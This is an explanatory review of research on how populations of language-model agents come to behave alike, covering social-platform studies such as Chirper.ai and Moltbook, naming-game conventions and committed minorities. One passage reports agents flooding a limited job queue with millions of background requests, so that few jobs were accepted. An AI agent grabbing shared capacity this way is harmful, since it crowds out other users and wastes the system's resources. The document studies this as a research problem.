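If the shopper's agent stops waiting for more proposals, the marketplace could hold all proposals for a minute and deliver them together, much as Gode and Sunder improved their market by collecting bids before matching them. Businesses would then gain nothing by replying in one second instead of 30, whichever model the shoppers used. If the agent instead prefers the top of the list, the marketplace would also have to shuffle the proposals. That would spread the advantage of being listed first evenly among businesses,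 but shoppers would still often miss the best offer until someone fixed the agents.

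## Platforms: influence, similarity and congestion

Sellers who all charge the same price may be following one another, or they may pay the same wholesale price. Social platforms pose the same problem on a much larger scale. If thousands of agents on a forum start to write in the same style, they may have picked it up from one another (*influence*). They may have joined because they already wrote that way (*homophily*, the tendency of similar individuals to connect). Or they may all have received the same new instruction. A log of their posts often fits all three explanations.

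### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski analysed this difficulty in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). He called it the *reflection problem*, comparing it to watching a person and their mirror image move together without knowing which one causes the other's movements.

A simple linear model shows why it is hard. Suppose agent $i$ writes $y_i$ posts a day, where

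$$y_i = a + \beta\,\bar y + \gamma z + u_i.$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average number of posts in the group, $z$ is a condition that all the agents share, such as the platform's instructions, and $u_i$ stands for individual quirks that average out to zero. The peer effect $\beta$ is how much an agent's own posting rises when the average rises by one. Averaging both sides over all agents and solving for $\bar y$ gives

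$$\bar y = \frac{a + \gamma z}{1-\beta}.$$

Suppose a new instruction would make each agent write one more post a day if it ignored the others. With a peer effect of 0.5, that extra post leads every agent to write another half a post, then a quarter, and so on. The average rises by $1/(1-0.5) = 2$ posts a day, twice the effect of the instruction without peer influence.

But agents that ignore one another and respond twice as strongly to the instruction would also write two more posts a day. The averages are identical, so data on averages can't distinguish the two populations, however much of it there is. Checking whether agents post more in groups that post more doesn't help either. Across many groups, an agent's posts rise one for one with its group's average whatever $\beta$ is, because the average is calculated from the agents' own posts.

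Manski also pointed out that people may respond to what their peers are like instead of what they do. An agent might post more because its neighbours' profiles describe them as journalists, even if they never post. Since the neighbours' characteristics also affect how much they post, averages can't separate this effect from the influence of their posting.

### Data that break the tie

The simplest solution is to give the new instruction to a random half of the agents. The two populations then react differently:

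| Change in posts per day | Peer effect 0.5, direct effect 1 | No peer effect, direct effect 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the instruction | +1.5 | +2 |
| Agents without it | +0.5 | 0 |
| Average | +1 | +1 |

The average is still the same, but agents without the instruction change only if they respond to the others. Such a change is a spillover effect, as in the vaccine trials.

An analyst can also randomise what agents see. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on a human platform in which a single randomly assigned upvote made further upvotes 32 percent more likely. The users and posts had not changed, so the vote itself must have influenced later votes.

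A third option uses missing links in the network. If A reads B's posts and B reads C's, but A never sees C's, a change in C's instructions can reach A only through B. This works when the links don't depend on hidden traits that also affect behaviour, which is a strong assumption where users choose whom to follow.

Without any such variation, researchers can match users who have similar traits but different contacts, though hidden traits remain a problem. Shalizi and Thomas proved that homophily and influence are generally impossible to separate in purely observational network data. A placebo test can at least show when matching has failed. In *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026), challenged Reddit users went on to write longer and more cautious comments than similar unchallenged users, but placebo events suggested that much of the difference came from the kind of people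 who get challenged.

An analyst can also measure $\beta$ directly in AI agents by showing one agent the same forum with different amounts of activity by others. Laboratory tests of this kind suggest that language models are easily influenced. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) reports that language models conformed to their peers more than people did in 11 of 12 comparisons. One might therefore expect a social network of these agents to become uniform very quickly.

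### Chirper.ai: friends who grow more alike

Chirper.ai is a social network like X, but all its users are language-model agents. They remember their past posts and actions, and most start with a written personality called a backstory. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analyses 7 million English posts that 32,000 of these agents wrote between April 2023 and May 2024.

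Hashemi and Macy represented the meaning of each post as a list of numbers, averaged the lists for each agent, and compared the averages. On average, agents were 1.91 times as similar to the accounts they followed as to other accounts. Hashemi and Macy conclude that agents are 1.91 times more likely to follow similar accounts, but the figure doesn't support this because it is a ratio of similarities, not probabilities. They also present it as similarity at the time of following, to exclude later influence, but their formula has no cut-off date, so it may include posts from after the follow.

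Connected agents became about six times as similar over a year, which is evidence for influence. This also happened among 4,805 agents without a backstory, so similar backstories can't be the whole explanation. Agents' posts also moved away from their backstories.

Hashemi and Macy call their study descriptive, and at least two other explanations are possible. Agents can unfollow each other, so the pairs still connected after a year may be the ones that had most in common. A change to the underlying model could also make all agents more alike, connected or not. Including pairs that later separated would test the first explanation, and comparing connected pairs with unconnected ones over the same months would test the second.

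An agent's neighbours also helped predict whether it leaned liberal or conservative. Predictions from the backstory alone scored 64 out of 100, and adding the neighbours' posts and opinions raised the score to 69. Homophily could produce the same improvement, because an agent's choice of friends may reveal traits that its backstory leaves out.

### Moltbook: little lasting influence

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026 and attracted far more agents. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for influence each time an agent commented on another's post. They measured how similar the agent's previous 20 posts and its next 20 posts were to the post it had commented on:

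$$\Delta = \text{similarity afterwards} - \text{similarity before}.$$

If commenting influenced the agents, $\Delta$ would usually be positive, but it averaged about zero and was much the same for randomly chosen posts from the same day. The comparison used same-day posts because a popular news story could make everyone's posts more similar for a day. Votes had no clear effect on content either. Agents moved towards the style of their successful posts no more than they did when the researchers shuffled the scores.

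*MoltNet* (2026) found signs of influence on the same platform. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and hostile comments early in a thread led to more conflict later. The findings are compatible because an agent may react strongly to a hostile thread it is reading, as in the laboratory tests, without this affecting its next 20 posts. Owners may also prompt their agents to post more after a success, which would look like agents responding to upvotes.

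Memory could explain why Chirper.ai seems to show lasting influence and Moltbook doesn't. But researchers disagree about how much Moltbook agents remember, and the platforms differ in many other ways. An analyst could test this by running copies of the same agents with and without memory on one platform.

#### Sorting or instant imitation

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed Moltbook for 100 days, during which 179,000 agents wrote 3.1 million posts. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 of the 42 active forums they studied and significantly less alike in eight. In the forums that converged, the agents that stayed longest showed no significant convergence. But newcomers' first posts were already more similar to their own forum (0.47 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning) than to a randomly chosen other forum (0.34). The researchers conclude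 that forums develop their own style mainly by attracting and keeping suitable agents.

This is a clever use of timing, but the argument works better for people than for language models. A person may need weeks to pick up a forum's jargon, whereas an agent can read a few posts and imitate them in its first contribution. Instant imitation would also make newcomers similar to existing members from the start, with no later convergence. It would explain why even agents with uninformative profiles, such as "An autonomous agent powered by AI", wrote first posts that suited their forum, although keeping to the forum's topic would explain that too.

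Assigning agents to forums at random and hiding the existing posts from half of them would show why agents in the same Moltbook forum post similarly. If newcomers' posts resemble the existing ones only when they can read them, the newcomers are imitating. If the resemblance appears without access to the existing posts, the forum's name and topic are enough to produce it. If it appears in neither group, the similarity on Moltbook must come from agents choosing forums that suit them.

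Keeping suitable agents probably plays a small part. Agents whose posts were typical of their forum stayed for 3.69 weeks on average, about two days longer than the others, which stayed for 3.40 weeks.

#### Human steering

Moltbook agents have human owners, who can tell them what to post. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to detect this from the timing of posts. An agent that runs by itself checks the platform on a schedule, so it should post at regular intervals, while a person steps in at irregular times. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3 percent as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8 percent as human-influenced (scores above 1). None of six widely reported phenomena, including claims of consciousness and a religion about crustaceans,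 started with a clearly autonomous account.

The method could easily misclassify an autonomous agent as human-influenced. Moltbook was offline for 44 hours during the 14 days studied. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, except for one 44-hour gap among 30 normal ones, scores 1.3. The platform also changed its recommended schedule from every four hours to every 30 minutes during the same period.

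Ning Li uses the shutdown to test the method, because owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. But the paper is inconsistent about which accounts returned first. In one passage, it was those with irregular timing; in another, agents on a regular schedule resumed before human operators did. The share of human-influenced accounts is therefore quite uncertain, though the study still gives good reason not to assume that agents came up with a viral post by themselves.

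#### One instruction file for everyone

Most Moltbook agents regularly download and follow the same instruction file, which is a clear example of Manski's common condition. All the file's examples of how to post used a forum called "general", and Zerhoudi and colleagues found 63.4 percent of all posts there. Automated cryptocurrency posts made up much of this total, so the examples explain only part of it. In the first days, 17.2 percent of posts referred to "my human". Ning Li points out that this phrase came from the platform's documentation, so agents need not have learned it from one another.

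Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instructions to see what happened when the platform changed them. On 8 February, the platform limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their average number of actions on the first day fell from 33 to 4. Around 1 March, a new version told agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48 percent. Mild advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until it became a step in the agents' checklist.

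These comparisons have no control group, because every agent could get the new file at the same time. The fall of 48 percent therefore combines the direct effect of the instruction with any peer effect, since agents also had fewer posts to respond to. Other events can also interfere. When the platform shortened the schedule on 5 February, the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90 to 32 percent. But Ning Li found that four accounts, which together wrote about a third of all comments in the early data, were active almost entirely on that day. Their disappearance could explain part of the fall. Sending each new file to a random half of the agents first would solve both problems.

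The effect of a shared language model is harder to isolate. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the behaviour that survived all six changes, such as a flattering tone and uniform vocabulary, to the models. That is plausible, but the changes mostly concerned how often agents posted and what they did on the platform, so they gave agents little reason to change their tone anyway. Only 1.5 percent of agents named the model they used, and 89 percent of those named Claude.

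Li, Han and colleagues accounted for model updates by subtracting each week's platform-wide average from the posts. This removes changes that affect all forums equally, but not those that affect only the forums where a particular model is common. An analyst with access to the agents could replay the same feeds through several models and check whether the differences between forums remain.

### A simulated platform without a complex algorithm

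Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by building the platform themselves. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) gave 500 simulated users personalities based on an American election survey. The users ran on GPT-4o-mini and could post, repost and follow one another. Each saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from other accounts. The researchers ran this platform five times for 10,000 steps.

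The users sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index,

$$\frac{\text{links between parties} - \text{links within parties}}{\text{all links}},$$

which averaged −0.84, meaning that about 92 percent of the links were within a party. Attention was also extremely unequal, with a tenth of the posts receiving 90 percent of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers.

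The researchers then tried six changes that others had proposed for real platforms, in more extreme forms than a company would probably adopt.

| Change | Main result |
|---|---|
| Show posts from unfollowed accounts in order of time | The most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203, but partisan users gained more of an advantage |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Attention became somewhat more equal, with no effect on sorting by party |
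| Favour posts from the other party | Little effect |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Links within a party fell to about 87 percent and partisan users lost most of their advantage, but attention became slightly more unequal |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Users followed and reposted more, with little effect on the network |
| Hide biographies | Little effect |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems may be rooted in the basic design of social media, where reposts determine whom users discover and follow, more than in ranking algorithms. Their results support this better for sorting by party than for unequal attention. Half of the original feed consisted of popular posts from accounts the user didn't follow, which is a simple form of algorithmic ranking. When they removed this ranking, the Gini coefficient for followers (0 if all users have the same number,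 1 if one user has them all) fell from 0.83 to 0.51, so a large part of the inequality came from the ranking.

The sorting may come from the agents instead of the design. Two other language models produced similar patterns, but language models may generally exaggerate how much people prefer their own party, as Chang and colleagues concluded about networks that language models generated. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) attributes polarisation in such simulations to how researchers construct the personas. An analyst could run the same platform with users who follow and repost at random, much as Gode and Sunder did with traders. Any inequality that remained would come from the rules, and any sorting that disappeared would have depended on the users' preferences.

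The evidence that partisan users attract more attention is also weak. The correlation between partisanship and number of followers was 0.11, so partisanship accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation, and in one of the five runs the correlation was 0.01. The study measured who followed whom, not whether anyone's opinions became more extreme. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that their simulation has the validation problems they have criticised in others, and they call their findings a starting point.

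The measured effect of changing a feed also depends on the choice of outcome, because the change can affect what users read and share even if it hardly changes whom they follow. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) exposed 13,835 simulated users to real posts from X and tried three ways to promote verified news. All three increased engagement with news, and moving it to the top of the feed had the largest effect. For one of the three, adding more news, the effect was in the same direction as in a comparable study with people.

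### When the same habit fills the queue

Agents can behave alike without any influence or homophily because they share a model and a situation. In an early version of its game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents didn't talk to one another to divide up the projects, though they could have.

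In these cases, agents make the same choice independently, whereas in an information cascade they copy earlier choices. An analyst could probably have predicted the branch names by asking one agent for a name many times. If it answered "mvp-game-loop" in 60 percent of trials, the analyst would expect about 18 of 30 agents to choose that name independently.

Similar behaviour does more harm when agents share a limited resource than when they give two stories the same title. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote background programs that requested a place up to 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and only 117 jobs were accepted, which is more than 20,000 requests for each job. At 30 requests per second each, ten such programs would make 2.4 million requests in just over two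 hours.

Asking repeatedly makes sense for a single agent because it gets a place sooner, and the queue can easily handle one agent doing this. When most agents do it, the queue has to use its capacity to reject requests, and each rejected agent has a reason to ask more often.

A small calculation shows why similarity matters here. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 20 percent chance of writing such a program, and the queue can cope with 30 of them. If the agents decide independently, about 20 will write one, with a standard deviation of 4, and there will be more than 30 less than 1 percent of the time. If they all make the same choice, the average is still 20, but the queue is overloaded 20 percent of the time, by all 100 agents at once. In between, the standard deviation is

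$$\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, $p$ is each one's chance of writing the program, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. With 100 agents, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 4 to 13. Testing one agent reveals $p$, but $\rho$ depends on what the agents have in common, including their model, their instructions and the moment at which they start.

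Anthropic attributes the congestion to similarity but doesn't report a test with different models or a different queue. It also doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted, so the 117 jobs don't show how much capacity the requests wasted. A useful test would run a single model and a mixture of models under each of two queue rules, with the numbers of agents and jobs held constant. One rule would be the existing one, and the other would give every agent a numbered ticket, so that asking again gained nothing.

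If mixing models ended the congestion under the existing rule, similarity between models would be an important cause. If every mixture still flooded the queue, the rule would be the more likely cause, because it rewards frequent requests and different models all end up making them. Runs with one model but different instructions and starting times would show whether the agents' shared situation matters more than their shared model.

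The analyst should also watch how the requests build up. In a mixed group, only one model might start by sending 30 requests per second, with the others adopting that rate after repeated rejections. The agents would then behave alike because of feedback, despite starting out different. Showing a single agent a recording of a congested queue would reveal whether it responds to rejections by sending requests more often.

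A ticket system should help in either case, but it has to count owners as well as agents, because an owner could otherwise get more places in the queue by registering more agents. Ning Li cites security researchers who reported that about 17,000 human accounts controlled a claimed 1.5 million agents on Moltbook.

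## Norms: how conventions form and whether single agents foretell them

Agents can behave alike because each benefits from doing what the others do. If most shopping agents write dates with the month first, a new agent avoids mistakes by doing the same, even though day first would work just as well if everyone used it. This is a *convention*, a shared solution that benefits each user because others use it too. Flooding a queue is different, because each agent would be better off if the others stopped. *Evolution of language* gives an object's name as an example of a convention. The link between word and object is arbitrary, but once people have settled on a word, it makes sense for everyone to use it.

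A *norm*, in the narrower sense, depends on approval or punishment. An agent that takes more than its share of the discounted coffee gains unless others object. An analyst can tell norms from conventions by removing the punishment. If agents could no longer report or block one another, they would still write dates the same way, but they might stop sharing the coffee.

### The naming game

Researchers mostly study conventions with the *naming game*, in which a population has to agree on a name for something without anyone in charge. In the classic version, every agent starts with an empty list of words. Each round pairs a random speaker with a random listener. The speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener also has that word, both delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it to its list.

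Suppose agent 1 invents "blip" and says it to agent 2, who adds it to its list. Agent 3 invents "zog" and also says it to agent 2, whose list is now "blip, zog". If agent 2 next says "zog" to agent 3, the two agents match and agent 2 deletes "blip". Agent 1 still uses "blip", so both words stay in use until one has disappeared from every list.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) adapts the game for language models. In each meeting, two random agents simultaneously pick a name from the same short list. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt shows an agent its last five meetings, with both players' choices and the points. It doesn't mention a population, so an agent has no reason to aim for general agreement. Each agent sees the list in a new random order at every meeting, so a habit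 of picking the first item can't determine the result.

Populations of 24 agents choosing from ten letters reached agreement whichever of the four tested models they ran on. With three of the models, this took about 15 rounds, each with as many meetings as there were agents. Groups of 200 agents running on Llama 3 also agreed.

Populations settled on some letters more often than others. When Llama 3 agents could use the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, which single agents already overwhelmingly preferred. The results were more surprising with only Q and M to choose from, because single agents with an empty memory picked each about half the time.

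The researchers also tested how firmly a population held to its choice. After all the agents had settled on one letter, the researchers made some of them always use the other letter and looked for the smallest such *committed minority* that converted the rest.

| Model | Single agents' first choice of M | Runs that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
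|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The three Llama models clearly have a collective bias towards M that doesn't show up in their first choices. The evidence for a collective bias in Claude is weak, because a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 percent of the time, and Claude populations were equally easy to tip in both directions.

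### Committed minorities

The thresholds in the table range from 2 percent of the population to 67 percent, a majority. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. This is unusual because most models of consensus treat it as permanent once reached, according to *The emergence of consensus*. The thresholds aren't strictly comparable between models because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three meetings and the researchers ran each test of those agents only three times.

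An analyst can calculate a threshold like this from the agents' responses. Suppose agents remember the last three words they heard and say whichever was more common. At first everyone says B, except for a committed share $p$ that always says A. If a share $s$ of all spoken words are A, an ordinary agent has heard A at least twice with probability $3s^2 - 2s^3$. The population therefore settles where

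$$s = p + (1-p)(3s^2 - 2s^3).$$

With 10 percent committed agents, A levels off at about 17 percent of all words and most agents keep saying B. Once the committed share $p$ exceeds one ninth, or about 11 percent, the only solution is $s = 1$, so everyone switches to A.

Flint Ashery and colleagues note that the threshold was about 25 percent in experiments with people. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites other human experiments in which researchers could predict the tipping point from measurable features of the population. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that two language models tipped at 20 percent, five needed 30 percent or more, and two others did not tip at any share the researchers tried.

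The threshold also depends on where the committed agents are in the network. Passaro and colleagues measured it in populations of 10,000 agents, on a network where a few agents had far more contacts than the rest. The median threshold was 3 percent when the committed agents had the most contacts, 16 percent when they were placed at random, and 35 percent when they had the fewest. For most of the models tested, these networks were also easier to tip than a population in which any agent can meet any other. A platform that lets its agents mix freely in tests could therefore overestimate how well they would resist manipulation.

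### How neutral agents produce a biased population

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias towards M by giving single Llama 3.1 agents short histories of play and recording what they chose next. Agents nearly always repeated their letter after a match and switched to their partner's after a mismatch, and neither habit favours Q or M.

The difference appeared after two mismatches in a row. Agents that had played M and then Q chose M in their next meeting 84.8 percent of the time. Agents that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time, though the two rates would be equal if agents treated the letters alike. By the third meeting, agents chose M 56.3 percent of the time on average. Agents then matched on M more often, which led them to repeat it, until the whole population used only M.

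The bias can arise without the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. A version of Llama 3.1 without that training was neutral between two random strings at first, but by the second meeting it chose one of them 63 percent of the time.

Largely the same team then studied the effect more systematically. Flint and colleagues used four models (Qwen QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) and eleven pairs of words, most of them about gender, race or age. For every combination, they simulated 1,000 populations of 24 agents. Interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways, each of which occurred with both Llama and GPT:

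- It amplified a preference. Agents choosing between "American" and "Mexican" leaned towards "Mexican" from the start, and populations settled on it more often than this would suggest.
- It created a preference. Agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but populations favoured "African".
- It reversed a preference. Agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but populations favoured "gay".

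The models' first choices between "her" and "his" were nearly identical, but Qwen and Phi populations favoured "her" while GPT and Llama populations favoured "his". Llama populations ended on the same word in almost every run, whereas GPT populations of this size had only mild biases.

### Why larger groups are more predictable

GPT's mild biases grew with the size of the group. As Flint and colleagues increased the population size, the share of runs that settled on "African" rather than "White" rose from 0.626 to 0.720, 0.981 and then 1.00. The same happened with the other models and word pairs, as long as the population could agree. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall" to around 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Size can also change which word is favoured. Llama populations preferred "gay" to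 "straight" only if they had at least six members.

In a small group, a few lucky matches early on can fill most agents' memories with the less favoured word. Luck matters less in a large group, where no single meeting affects more than a tiny share of the population. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, derived a formula for this from a simple model in which each speaker says one word and the listener moves part of the way towards it. The favoured word wins with a probability of about

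$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-Nh/\alpha}},$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $h$ measures the bias in what speakers say, and $\alpha$ is how far a listener moves. Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$ and $h = 0.01$, which is enough to turn even odds into 50.25 percent. The favoured word then wins 60 percent of the time among 8 agents, 98 percent among 80, and practically always among 800. In Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o, groups of 8 varied in whether they settled on "Dog" or "Cat", while groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat". Agreement is therefore no evidence that the agents reasoned their way to a good answer.

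#### The equation for a very large population

For populations so large that luck no longer matters, Flint and colleagues used mean-field theory. They sorted agents by the contents of their memory and tracked the share $x_k$ of agents with each memory $k$:

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j \;-\; x_k.$$

The product $x_i x_j$ is the chance that an agent with memory $i$ meets one with memory $j$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the chance that the first agent then has memory $k$. The sum therefore represents the agents that arrive at memory $k$, and $-x_k$ represents those that leave it, because every meeting updates the memory. All the $P_k(i,j)$ follow from a single agent's probabilities of saying each word.

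A smaller example shows how these probabilities decide the winner. Suppose agents remember only the last two words they heard. They repeat a word they heard twice, and if they heard one of each, they say A 60 percent of the time. If a share $y$ of agents now say A, the share after everyone's memory has been refreshed is

$$y^2 + 2 \times 0.6 \times y(1-y).$$

Starting from an even split, the share of agents saying A rises to 55 percent, then 60, then 65, and eventually 100. The share can stop changing only at 0 or 100 percent. The state at 0 percent is *unstable*, because a tiny share of agents saying A grows by a factor of 1.2 each time. The state at 100 percent is *stable*, because small departures from it die out.

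Flint and colleagues made the same check for their full equation by computing the rate at which a small disturbance grows. For Llama choosing between "White" and "African", the rate is 0.433 when everyone says "White" and −0.453 when everyone says "African". The positive rate means that even a population that had fully agreed on "White" would move away from it after a small disturbance. For GPT, both rates are negative (−0.616 and −0.918), so either word could last once everyone used it. Large GPT populations still end up with "African" because agents with empty memories start in its *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points that lead to it.

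The calculation also explains why some populations never agree. When Llama agents choose between "less" and "more", both rates are positive, and large simulated populations did not settle on either word.

### What a single agent foretells

These studies seem to contradict each other because they measured different things. Flint Ashery and colleagues wrote that collective bias "is not easily deducible from analyzing isolated agents", but the follow-up deduced it from measurements of isolated agents. An agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, does not predict which word will win. In the example above, agents could be equally likely to choose either word first, and the population would still end up with A because of what agents do after hearing one of each word.

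An agent's responses to all possible memories predict the winner if the population is large enough. In smaller populations they predict each word's odds of winning, such as 62.6 percent for "African". Flint and colleagues checked these predictions against live models. For Phi-4 agents that remembered three meetings, the live answers differed significantly from the measured probabilities for 4 of the 64 full memories, about as many as expected by chance. Live populations in three combinations of model and word pair also settled on each word about as often as the simulated ones.

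This success was partly guaranteed, as it was with the cascades that Baumann and Starnini studied, because the measurement covered everything the agents could see. The success also relied on a prompt that made agents name their choice before giving reasons, so that the researchers could read the probabilities directly.

The responses also have to go through the full calculation, because an analyst has to follow the game further to see which memories agents will actually have. After one meeting, Llama 3.1 agents chose Q slightly more often than M, averaged over the possible memories, so an analyst who stopped there would have wrongly predicted that Q would win.

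The calculation also depends on using the right network. Passaro and colleagues placed agents with the same measured responses on four kinds of network. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 had the same usual winner on every network, and the other two, both for GPT, did not. When any agent could meet any other, "she" beat "he" in 95 percent of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more. When each agent had only four fixed partners, "he" won 71 percent of runs with 1,000 agents and all of them with 100,000. These populations are still separable, but the winner can't be predicted from the agents alone.

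It would be convenient if a few numbers could replace the long list of memories. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, tried this with the classic game, letting a language model decide whether to accept a word. They describe the listener by two rates: $\pi$, how often it accepts a word that is on its list, and $\phi$, how often it accepts one that isn't. Their theory predicts agreement if

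$$3\pi - 2\phi > 1.$$

A perfect listener has $\pi = 1$ and $\phi = 0$ and easily passes the test. But Phi-3 agents at the most random setting accepted words on their list only about 30 percent of the time, too low to pass, and their lists still shrank quickly to about one word each. At the least random setting they passed, at about 75 percent, but had not agreed by the end of the simulation. Two rates seem too few to describe this model, perhaps because its answers depend on list length. De Nobili and colleagues measured the rates inside running populations, so the study doesn't test prediction from single agents.

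### Are the agents only repeating what they have read?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions are spontaneous. Language models were probably trained on research about coordination games, so they might recognise the game and reproduce its known result. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most models identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer models, though still many, correctly predicted that the whole game would converge.

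Barrie and Törnberg also complained that the simulation code makes agents keep only the word that last produced a match, which would make agreement trivial. Such a rule can't explain the later results of Flint and colleagues, whose agents just add each new meeting to memory and drop the oldest.

The original team, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, answered the main objection in their 2025 *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They asked several models whether the game involved one other player or a whole population, and every answer was one other player. An agent that believed this and stuck to its first successful name would delay general agreement, because different pairs start out with different names. They also point out that committed minorities can overturn a convention, that Llama 3.1 populations drop Q by themselves, and that the collective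 biases differ between models.

The last two points are the most convincing, since no textbook recommends M over Q. The committed minorities are weaker evidence, because an agent that had learned from textbooks to copy its recent partners would also give in to a persistent minority. On the other side, a model's ability to name a game when asked doesn't show that it uses this knowledge when it plays.

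The objection matters most to researchers who want to learn about people. If language models agree because their training data describes human conventions, their agreement is poor evidence of how human conventions arise. The source of the models' behaviour matters much less for predicting AI agents. If an agent copies its partners because its training data included game theory, its measured responses still predict what the population will do.

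Several tests could help settle the dispute. Barrie and Törnberg would accept a new game that no model can have read about, though inventing one is hard. They also suggest looking inside a model for signs that it recognises the game, or measuring how well it predicts the prompt, since it should predict familiar text better. They doubt that disguising the words would be enough. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already replaced the letters with random strings and rewritten the prompt, and populations still showed biased agreement. This rules out a bias toward particular letters as the explanation, but the models may still have recognised the game.

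Another useful test would keep the game but remove the interaction, by showing each agent random choices in place of its partners' real ones. If the agents still settled on the same name, they would not have needed one another to agree. Agents may already have agreed without needing one another in the benchmarking study that measured tipping points. With five models, the agents matched in all of the first twenty meetings, always on the first name in the list, which an agent picking at random would choose one time in ten. These agents agreed before they had much chance to influence one another, which is the same problem as with the platform, where a common cause looks like influence.

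### When agents can see the whole group

Agents in the naming game know only about their own recent meetings. The agents in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, by De Marzo and two coauthors, instead read a list of everyone's current opinion before choosing between two equally good options. Most models followed the S-shaped curve from the earlier section on measuring agents, without the term for a built-in preference.

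If $\beta$, which measures how strongly agents follow the majority, is below 1, neither option gains a lasting lead. For all agents to agree within a reasonable time, $\beta$ must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group size. That threshold is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, $\beta$ also fell as groups grew, so each of these models had a group size beyond which agreement was practically impossible. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $\beta$ was still well above the required strength at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. When a group of 150 Llama 3 agents split every time it failed to agree, it broke up into small groups that stayed together. The limit rose steeply with the models' general ability, so it may be much higher for current models.

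Larger groups therefore agree less easily when agents see everyone's opinions, while in the naming game they become more predictable. An agent's prompt in the naming game looks the same whether the population has 24 members or 24,000. When agents see everyone, each new member makes the list of opinions longer, and the agents respond differently to a longer list. An analyst can reuse measurements from a small group in the naming game, but has to repeat them for each group size in the other setting.

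### Norms that depend on punishment

Few researchers seem to have tried the same kind of prediction for norms of cooperation. Zhang and colleagues measured agents' values with questionnaires, then ran the agents in a simulated factory community where they could give each other resources or attack each other. Removing benevolence from all agents made the population collapse quickly, while changing how much they valued conformity had almost no effect.

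Those results came from simulating the whole community, and the questionnaires couldn't have replaced that simulation. A benevolence score doesn't show what an agent does after an attack or when a neighbour refuses to share. The study measures social support as acts of cooperation minus acts of betrayal, so this measure can't show whether agents cooperate out of goodwill or fear of retaliation either.

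Willis and colleagues came closer to a prediction. They had language models write strategies as programs, so they could compute a program's response to every history of play. Many programs punished selfishness by ceasing to contribute, but the players learned only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't single out a cheater.

To predict whether a norm will hold, an analyst would have to measure whether an agent punishes a cheater when doing so leaves it worse off, whether it stops cheating after being punished, and whether it punishes others for failing to punish cheaters. Agents also have to remember who did what. In a group of 24, an agent that remembers only whether each of the others cooperated last time can have $2^{23}$, or about 8.4 million, possible memories, compared with 1,365 in the naming game.

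Most of these may not matter. The analyst could change what an agent remembers about a bystander and check whether the agent treats its current partner differently. If it never does, only the partner's record matters, and two memories are enough to measure how the agent treats that partner.
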